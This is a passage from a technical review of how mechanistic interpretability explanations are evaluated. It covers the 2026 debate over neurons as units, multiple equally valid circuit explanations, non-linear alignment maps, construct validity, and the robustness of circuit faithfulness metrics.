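Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) doubt that any single score is enough. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they draw a list of explanatory virtues from four approaches in the philosophy of science. Bayesians judge an explanation by how probable it makes the evidence and how plausible it was beforehand. Thomas Kuhn's criteria are accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. David Deutsch requires an explanation to be hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would ruin its fit with the evidence. On the nomological approach, explanations are better if they follow from general laws.

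The result is a profile of how each explanation does on each virtue. The IOI algorithm would do well on simplicity, and the 26-head circuit would do better on the range of interventions it covers. If one explanation is at least as good on every virtue and better on some, it is the better one regardless of how much each virtue matters. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they combine several virtues. In that approach, researchers use an explanation to write a formal proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy, and judge the proof by its length and the strength of its guarantee.

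Even with a profile, researchers still have to choose units for measuring simplicity across neurons, heads and algorithms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a clear definition of simplicity among the remaining tasks.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In the autumn of 2026, researchers argued publicly about whether individual neurons are a good unit of explanation after all. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. That evidence had led many of them to sparse autoencoders.

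Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on what counts as one job. One neuron that detected "iy" during training went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as a single concept that has branched out, but a stricter rater could count two. The result also depends on how many weak activations the rater includes.

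In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) from Goodfire report more direct measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. With the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage.

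The 73% is more informative than the 95%. Random text is an easy comparison, so a vague description such as "text about geography" might pass, as vague descriptions did on FIND's multiple-choice test. Simulation requires the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap study both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

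One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated topics, but its effect on the output is the same in both. The Anthropic figure of 1% is a percentage of cases, while Cammarata's 90% is a percentage of poles, so the two numbers support similar conclusions without confirming each other.

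The critics mostly question how much follows from these findings. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects several reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models remains unexplained. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts, Hilton and Nanda all commented before the two technical papers came out in November.

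*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raises a more specific criticism about size. It measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
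|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose twentyfold. Larger models therefore look simpler when measured by share and more complex when measured by number. MIB has the same ambiguity because it measures circuit size as a share of connections, and 1% of a large model's connections is far more to read than 1% of GPT-2's.

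The Goodfire figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, an MLP block that processes every token, untouched. According to inneratom-ai, including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under the Goodfire rule from 7.8% for the routed experts alone to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same loss. That is still fairly sparse, but no one could read an explanation with 286,000 neurons per token, in a model like the largest Gemma 3, without further grouping.

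testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but shifts attention to the choice of prompts, recalling that researchers wanted interpretability to help anticipate problems in novel situations. An average rise of 2.9% in loss could conceal a large rise on a few unusual prompts.

No existing benchmark could settle the whole dispute. In MIB, sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, but MIB's "neurons" are coordinates of any hidden vector, and its tests on Gemma and Llama used the residual stream. Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap all use the word to mean the hidden units inside MLP blocks. A team could submit those units to MIB to test whether a few of them hold a chosen variable, such as a city's continent, but the results wouldn't show whether most neurons have one job.

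Benchmarks are more useful for the narrower question of whether neurons give smaller circuits than learned features do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, which supports using neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested the practical value of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

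The claim that 90% of poles have one main job needs a different test, and inneratom-ai plans a labeling study, but raters could still disagree about whether "diy" and "do it yourself" are one concept. Researchers could avoid counting concepts by writing equally long descriptions of neurons and autoencoder features from the same model, then comparing how accurately each set predicts activations and the effects of ablation on the same text. A neuron with two unrelated jobs would need a longer description to reach the same accuracy, even if raters disagreed about where one job ended and the other began.

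## Can incompatible explanations of one network all pass the tests?

Scoring explanations by their predictions works only if wrong explanations eventually make wrong predictions. Two results from 2025 suggest that wrong explanations might pass all the usual tests.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call two explanations incompatible if both explain the same behavior by the same strategy, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The 26-head IOI circuit and the three-line algorithm wouldn't count as incompatible, because they simplify GPT-2 in different ways.

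Their first example is a network they trained to compute XOR. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They wanted to know which simpler logic gates the network uses along the way, and which neurons compute them.

They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Then they worked through each circuit layer by layer, listing every logic gate that fitted each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

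A made-up network shows how two different readings of one circuit can both fit every ordinary run. Suppose neuron A takes the value 0, 1 or 2 when zero, one or two inputs are on, and neuron B takes the value 0, 0.5 or 1.5. The output is 3A − 4B, which gives 0, 1 and 0, matching XOR. If we count A as "on" from 1 upward and B as "on" only at 1.5, then A computes OR, B computes AND, and the output is "A and not B". If we count A as "on" only at 2 and B as "on" from 0.5 upward, then A computes AND, B computes OR, and the output is "B and not A".

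An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. On the input (0, 1), A is 1, B is 0.5 and the output is 1. If we replace A with its value from (0, 0), the output drops to −2, which counts as false. The first reading predicts this drop because OR has been switched off, while the second predicts no change because AND was off in both runs. The researchers checked the 45,543 readings against activations on validation data, not against swaps, so some of them might fail a test like this one.

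They did use swaps when they searched in the other direction, starting from algorithms. They took two candidate algorithms for XOR and tried to match each algorithm's gates to every possible group of neurons. Even after they discarded matches that a broader match already contained, 159 matches had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including matches for both algorithms.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are undercounts, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

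It is hard to know how far this extends to language models, which learn a huge number of tasks at once. When the researchers trained one small network on several logic gates, the number of explanations fell with each added gate up to four, then stopped falling significantly. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one in their experiments either, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

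### Any algorithm fits any network

The XOR search matched gates only to neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is more flexible, because it can rotate the activations first. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that some map then gives a perfect match between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, under these conditions:

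- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second condition if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but it seems to hold in practice.

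The two-digit addition example shows why the proof works. Suppose we want to show that a network stores the carry, whether or not it does.

1. Each input has its own activation vector, so the vector identifies the input. The map rewrites the vector so that every single coordinate also identifies the input, like a serial number. There are enough real numbers to do this for countably many inputs.
2. We assign one coordinate to the carry. Anyone who knows the code can look up the carry from that serial number.
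3. We run the network on 17 + 25 and overwrite the carry coordinate with its value from 30 + 47. The result is a mixture, with one serial number for 30 + 47 and the rest for 17 + 25. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map is free to turn it back into any activation vector that isn't already taken.
4. The mixture identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out that the algorithm would answer 32. By the third condition, some activation vector makes the network answer 32. Vectors close to it do the same, so there are always unused ones left. The map turns the mixture into one of them.

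The swap now gives 32, as the carry hypothesis predicts. But we could have started with an algorithm that computes the two digits of the answer separately and stores the tens digit. For the same swap, it predicts 72, with the 7 from 77 and the 2 from 42. Another map would turn the mixture into a vector that makes the network answer 72, and this algorithm would also have an IIA of 100%. In both cases the map, not the network, works out the effect of the swap.

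The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training on a finite set of examples, or that a map found this way would work on new inputs. It also covers only swaps whose values come from real inputs, so an intervention that sets a variable to some other value could still expose the mismatch.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

In practice, Sutter and colleagues often found such maps by training. They compared maps that only select neurons, linear maps like those in DAS, and non-linear maps made from a reversible neural network, whose steps can all be undone.

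For IOI, they used an algorithm with a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named in the sentence. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, the IIA was 100% at every size in models with random weights. These untrained models can't do the task, so they have no IOI mechanism to find. The theorem doesn't cover them, because it requires a network that solves the task, so the practical problem is wider than the theorem implies.

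They also repeated the DAS experiment on judging whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. With linear maps, the IIA of the both-equalities model fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network had used the two equalities by then. With non-linear maps, IIA stayed nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network used them. Even when the network had random weights, IIA was more than 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

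The only hypothesis that failed was the model that stores only the identity of the first object, which stayed near 50% with every kind of map. According to the theorem, a perfect map should exist, and with only 1,000 training examples the non-linear map did reach 99% on those examples. With 1.28 million, it couldn't get above 55%, even on its own training data. The map was probably too small to memorize that many cases, so a bigger one might have allowed this hypothesis to pass too.

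The most worrying experiment used a network whose algorithm was known. For any three statements p, q and r, the formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always agree, but the first has "p and q" and "q and r" as intermediate steps, while the second has "q" and "p or r". Sutter and colleagues trained a network to store the first pair of steps in its second layer. With linear maps from that layer, the correct algorithm scored almost perfectly and its rival scored about 75%. With non-linear maps, the gap between their scores almost vanished. In another network, trained on the second algorithm, the rival's score rose from about 65% with linear maps to 100% with non-linear ones.

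A single case shows what the non-linear map must be doing. Suppose only p is true in the base input and only q is true in the counterfactual. In the first algorithm, both stored steps are false in both inputs, so no swap changes the output from false. In the second algorithm, swapping in q from the counterfactual makes p and q both true, so the output, "q and (p or r)", should become true. To get that result from the first network, a map has to recover information about q that the network's algorithm has discarded.

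### The choice of map

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both of these networks, so the obvious response is to allow only linear maps. But they would miss any variable that a network might store non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols this way, with each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's magnitude. They also note that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. The lack of examples is some reason to favor linear maps, though it may partly reflect that most researchers have looked only with linear tools.

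This is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper. If a linear map scores low, the hypothesis may be false or the map may be too simple, as with the carry variable in MIB. A flexible map can score high even when the hypothesis is false, because the map may supply the mechanism itself. The organizers of the BlackboxNLP shared task were cautious about their non-linear entries for this reason.

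Restricting the maps also doesn't prevent the XOR result. The 159 perfect matches used groups of ordinary neurons, with no rotation, and two different algorithms still passed.

Another option is to report how complex a map has to be. Sutter and colleagues followed the largest of their Pythia models through training. The model began to learn IOI at around step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. A curve of accuracy against complexity therefore contains information that a single IIA omits. But if one algorithm reaches 90% with a linear map and another reaches 99% with a two-layer map, nobody has a principled way to say which explains the network better.

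Researchers who used probes had the same argument several years earlier. Some measured how well a probe could learn arbitrary labels, to see how much of its accuracy came from memorization. Others plotted a probe's accuracy against its complexity or measured its description length. Sutter and colleagues say the probing literature never settled the matter, so using its remedies here will probably help but not end the dispute.

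A less demanding safeguard is to run the same test on an untrained network. If the same kind of map gets 100% on random weights, then 100% on the trained model is no evidence for the hypothesis. This check would have immediately revealed the problem with the IOI result. It is less useful for choosing between two algorithms proposed for a trained network, because both may beat the untrained baseline.

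### New inputs and the philosophical defense

A map that has memorized its training examples should fail on new ones. In the main IOI experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. So the perfect score on random weights depended on names shared between the training and test sentences.

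This is probably the most useful reply, but how much it helps depends on how new the inputs are. In the experiment with p, q and r, the wrong algorithm still passed when the researchers tested the maps on inputs they hadn't used in training. Those inputs came from the same distribution as the training data. A harder split, like the one with new names, might have distinguished the two algorithms, but the researchers don't report one for this task.

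Generalization is also central to Geiger and colleagues' defense of causal abstraction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They connect the theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that if almost any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues argue that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which class of maps we admit. They accept that if we admit all maps, every network meeting the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task.

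They don't think this makes the notion useless. With a perfect map, however strange, we know exactly how to intervene on the network to get the effect that the algorithm predicts. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for control. But the map lacks explanatory value, because we usually want to know what a system will do in new cases or after more training, rather than understand one fixed list of inputs and outputs.

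Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and can tell whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child does this by computing "same" or "different" for each pair and then comparing the results, we can predict that the child will also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A contrived mapping fitted to the shapes and faces gives us no such prediction. Geiger and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task.

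The defense gives a reason to care about generalization, but it doesn't settle which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues want an algorithm's variables to be located in parts that are "native to how the system works", and they expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system and task. A benchmark can't apply that standard until someone defines "native". They also understate how easy it is to find bad maps. They write that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees. This is true of the first-object hypothesis but not of IOI in untrained models.

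Stricter tests such as the Causal Abstraction Error would catch some false matches that IIA misses, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a flexible enough map could pass those tests too.

### Rivals, or one mechanism described twice

Two explanations that pass the same tests aren't always in conflict. Physicists can write classical mechanics in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form, with different basic quantities and identical predictions, and few of them worry about which is right. Some of the 159 matches in the XOR network may be compatible in a similar way. If a network computes OR in its first hidden layer and copies the result to the second, a match to either layer will pass, though most people would call this one mechanism. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions isn't enough by itself to establish where a variable is. Benchmarks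 meant to assess location therefore have to test it separately.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Two explanations can therefore both pass on one network without being equivalent. For example, "OR and not AND" and "exactly one input is on, either the first or the second" both compute XOR, but we could build a network that stores the OR and the AND and has no separate signal for "only the first". With a suitably restricted class of maps, that network would fit the first explanation but not the second, so the two are not equivalent.

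Nobody can list every network that fits an explanation, so Sun and Toneva developed an approximate test called Congruity, which compares two models without needing an explanation of either.

1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit. These changes shouldn't affect the mechanism.
2. Measure how similar two models' activations are by how well a linear function converts one set into the other, in both directions.
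3. Ask whether the first model is at least as close to its own variant as to the second model. Then ask the same question from the second model's side.
4. Repeat n times and count the number of yeses, s. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models share a mechanism, each answer is like a coin toss, so 100 rounds should give about 100 yeses out of 200 and a score near 1. If the mechanisms differ, each model will nearly always be closer to its own variant. For example, 190 yeses would give a score of 1 − |1.9 − 1| = 0.1.

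Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that count them to detect duplicates, and trained 100 networks to follow each one, using the method behind InterpBench. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The test therefore seems to detect degrees of similarity, which a yes-or-no criterion would miss.

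They then applied it to IOI. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit, and that Pythia models of various sizes share another. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. The higher scores within families are encouraging, but models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which might make their activations alike for reasons unrelated to IOI.

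Flexible maps are a problem for this test too. Sun and Toneva prove upper and lower bounds that link the distance between two explanations to the similarity of the models' activations. The upper bound includes a term for how much the networks that fit each explanation can vary. If any map is allowed, nearly every network fits every explanation, so that term reaches its maximum and similar activations no longer imply similar explanations.

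Two explanations can also be compatible without being equivalent. The both-equalities and left-equality models can both be true of the same network, but they aren't equivalent, because a network could compute the left equality without storing the right one separately. A benchmark that sorted explanations only into "same" and "different" would treat a less detailed explanation as incompatible with a more detailed one.

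### Accepting more than one right answer

If several explanations pass every test that a benchmark allows, ranking one above another is arbitrary. An answer key that listed only one of the 85 perfect XOR circuits would mark the other 84 as at least partly wrong. MIB's circuit track mostly avoids this problem because it scores circuits by what they do. Benchmarks that report precision and recall against a single circuit are more likely to have it. They could list every circuit that passes and compare each submitted circuit with the closest one on the list, but this is feasible only for very small networks.

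For larger networks, organizers could give the same rank to entries that no permitted intervention distinguishes. They would have to fix the class of alignment maps in advance, because with unlimited maps every algorithm for the task would tie. They would also have to search for interventions on which the tied entries disagree, because the entries would mostly agree on a random sample. Wang and colleagues did this for IOI by altering sentences so that the name signal and the position signal conflicted.

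## Do faithfulness scores measure how good an explanation is?

When an intervention does separate two circuits, benchmarks rank them by faithfulness. The ranking is useful only if the higher-scoring circuit is the better explanation. Nobody can check this directly on GPT-2 because its correct explanation is unknown. Psychologists have the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and they have had a standard answer to it for about seventy years.

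### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as hostility or the ability to plan. It calls such a quality a construct, and defines a test's construct validity as the degree to which its scores measure the construct. An employer who uses a test with blocks to predict how well people will work can compare the scores with their later work and needn't care what the test measures, but a psychologist who says that a test measures anxiety has no single result to compare the scores with.

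Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl therefore imagine more results. The scores have a correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career goals, which counts against ambition. No single comparison is decisive, but together they make anxiety the more plausible reading.

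The measures used for comparison can be faulty as well. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a fairly easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If a test disagrees with that rating, the rating may be wrong. A measure can also become more trusted than the standard it was first judged by. People first valued thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, and later trusted them over touch because they were more consistent and fitted a theory of heat.

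Validity is also a matter of degree. Suppose creativity has nothing to do with knowledge, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity, and at most 84% can reflect it. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, squaring 0.60 gives a tentative lower bound of 36% for creativity's share. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation.

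Researchers now usually divide this work into separate checks. A valid score correlates with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity), does not vary with unrelated qualities (discriminant validity), and predicts what the quality should predict (predictive validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the first two as the core of Cronbach and Meehl's idea. For example, scores on different benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should correlate to some degree if they all measure the same ability.

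AI researchers often skip these checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence for their benchmark's construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice either, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

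### How ablation choices change the score

A circuit's faithfulness score is meant to measure how well the circuit matches the computation that the network performs on a task. The score should therefore depend on the circuit, and as little as possible on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices that researchers make in every test of this kind.

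| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Units of the circuit | heads and MLP blocks; heads split into query, key and value; neurons; sparse features |
| What to ablate | components, connections or whole paths |
| Replacement value | zero, random noise, an average, or a value from another input |
| Token positions | all of them, or only specific ones |
| Direction | remove the signal from a normal run, or restore it in an altered run |
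| Parts to change | the circuit, or everything outside it |

The options in the table allow 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 combinations, though some make little sense. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

Small changes to these choices often gave the same circuit a very different score. For example, Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole components, which is more permissive. In a LessWrong post also called *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller and colleagues report that under a more precise test, the IOI circuit appeared much less faithful than the original paper had suggested. They report the same for a published circuit that completes Python docstrings, the comments that describe a function.

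The direction of a faithfulness test also affects how strict it is. Researchers can run an altered prompt and insert the circuit's normal activations, but part of the normal signal can then travel onward through connections outside the circuit. A stricter test is to run the normal prompt and replace the signals on every connection outside the circuit, so that the normal signal can reach the output only through the circuit. Researchers have used both tests to measure faithfulness.

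Miller and colleagues go further and conclude that a set of prompts has no correct circuit until someone chooses an ablation. Suppose the replacement values for an IOI sentence come from a sentence with three unrelated names. Everything outside the circuit then carries the wrong names, so the circuit has to supply both the names and the fact that one of them is repeated. If the replacement values instead come from a sentence where Mary is the giver rather than John, the names are the same as in the original sentence, and the circuit only has to supply which one is repeated. A circuit without the parts that carry the names could pass the second test and fail the first.

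On this view, a low score under one ablation and a high score under another can both be correct, because the circuit is performing a different task under each. A score then means little unless readers know which ablation was used, and scores from papers that used different ablations aren't comparable. The problem also affects tests of whether an automatic method recovers a published circuit, because finding that circuit also required choosing an ablation. MIB makes scores comparable by using the same ablation for every method, but any bias in that ablation then affects the whole ranking.

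The formula can also mislead. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* warns that the formal definitions of faithfulness, completeness and minimality sometimes give counterintuitive results. For example, the usual faithfulness ratio compares averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the network's logit difference is 3 on one sentence and 4 on another, while the circuit's is 6 and 1, both average 3.5 and the ratio is a perfect 1. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) went beyond averages by testing three published circuits on the inputs where they diverged most from the full model.

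### Ranking circuits of equal size

These problems wouldn't matter much for a benchmark if every reasonable score still ranked the circuits correctly. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested whether, between two circuits of the same size, the one with the higher faithfulness score also reproduced the model's behavior better. They matched the sizes so that neither circuit had an advantage from containing more of the network.

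They used four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models and ten InterpBench networks, whose mechanisms are known. The four tasks are IOI, docstring completion, predicting the letters of an acronym, and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model continues a text like "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" and should complete the year with a number above 12.

Each circuit gets a faithfulness score F and a behavior score Q. For F, Geng and colleagues run the circuit on 100 prompts with everything outside it ablated, and compare its output probabilities with the full model's:

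F = −average of Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the probability the full model gives to a token, q is the probability the circuit gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, so a higher F means a closer match.

Q is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's answers, even when the full model is wrong. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of answers above the starting number. Geng and colleagues always measure Q by resampling, taking the replacement values from three other prompts each time, even when they use mean or zero ablation for F.

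A pair is misranked if one circuit, B, behaves better than the other, W, but has a lower faithfulness score:

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Geng and colleagues' first experiment didn't use a search method. They took each known or published circuit, removed between one part and 75% of its parts at random, and added the same number from outside it. Faithfulness measured by resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the language-model tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench networks.

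The misranking rate depended heavily on the type of ablation. On Greater-Than, it rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, so choosing the circuit with the lower score would have worked better than choosing the one with the higher score. In the misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit's Q was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. But zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs and zero ablation only 3.9%.

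The second experiment used circuits from four automatic methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns by gradient descent which connections to keep. Geng and colleagues ran every method 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks, with the average loss of Q in those pairs in brackets.

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
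|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

A score unrelated to behavior would misrank about half of the pairs, or somewhat fewer because ties don't count as misranked. By that standard, 24.4% is poor. However, the losses under resampling are small. For IOI, Q comes from 300 answers, so one percentage point is only three answers, and some reversals could be sampling error. EAP-IG probably has the highest rate partly because its circuits are so similar. On Greater-Than, their average Q was 99.7%, which leaves little real difference between them to detect.

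The edited circuits vary more, so they give a better idea of how often a score leads to a serious mistake. On the four language-model tasks, resampling misranked 5.7% of all pairs, but the loss was at least five percentage points in only 0.7% of all pairs. Zero ablation misranked 32% of all pairs, and the loss was that large in 21%. Faithfulness measured by resampling therefore seems fairly good at detecting badly damaged circuits but much less reliable for choosing between two good ones, which is what a leaderboard of closely matched methods requires.

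Some misrankings also come from a difference between F and Q that isn't really an error. Suppose the full model gives Mary a probability of 0.60 and John 0.40. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.95 and 0.05. The KL divergence is 0.02 for the first circuit and 0.56 for the second, so the first has the better faithfulness score, but only the second gives the full model's answer, Mary. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change near the boundary between two answers can have this effect. Calling the first circuit "worse" assumes that the final answer matters more than the probabilities.

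Changing the formula didn't solve the problem. On the circuits from the automatic methods, resampling misranked 18.0% of the language-model pairs when scored by KL divergence, 16.4% by logit difference and 17.6% by probability difference.

### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues blame much of the misranking on what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components may behave differently than they do in the full network.

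Suppose a component becomes active only when its inputs add up to more than 1. In the full network, it gets 0.5 from other parts of the circuit and a steady 0.8 from outside, so it is active. Zero ablation removes the outside input, which leaves a total of 0.5, so the component is inactive. Another circuit with a cruder component that needs no outside input may then get a higher score, even though the network relies on the first component.

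To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs, half from the language-model tasks and half from InterpBench. In every pair, Q differed by at least 0.5 percentage points and the faithfulness scores were in the wrong order on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the full network's signals on connections outside the circuits.

1. Choose a random subset of the places that receive signals from outside the circuits, starting with 80% of them.
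2. Give those places the signals they would receive in the full network, and leave the rest of the ablation unchanged.
3. Check whether the better circuit now has the higher faithfulness score.
4. Try ten subsets at this size, then repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%.
5. Test the successful subsets on the second set of prompts, and count a pair as repaired only if the order is right there too.

This repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 pairs, restoring only about 5% of the places was enough. The first successful subset at that level had a median of 17 restored connections.

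The result is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to misranking, because the circuits stayed the same and the repairs worked on new prompts. But the 96% figure overstates how much of the misranking they explain. Each pair had up to 50 chances to succeed, and a small disturbance may be enough to reverse the order of two close scores. It would help to know how often the same procedure could turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues caution that the restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute by itself, so they don't propose restoration as a way to score circuits.

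If repairing a circuit with just 17 connections from outside it is enough to change which circuit looks better, perhaps the components that supply those connections belong in the explanation. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods could represent these supporting inputs separately from the components that carry out the task.

### The objection to the yardstick

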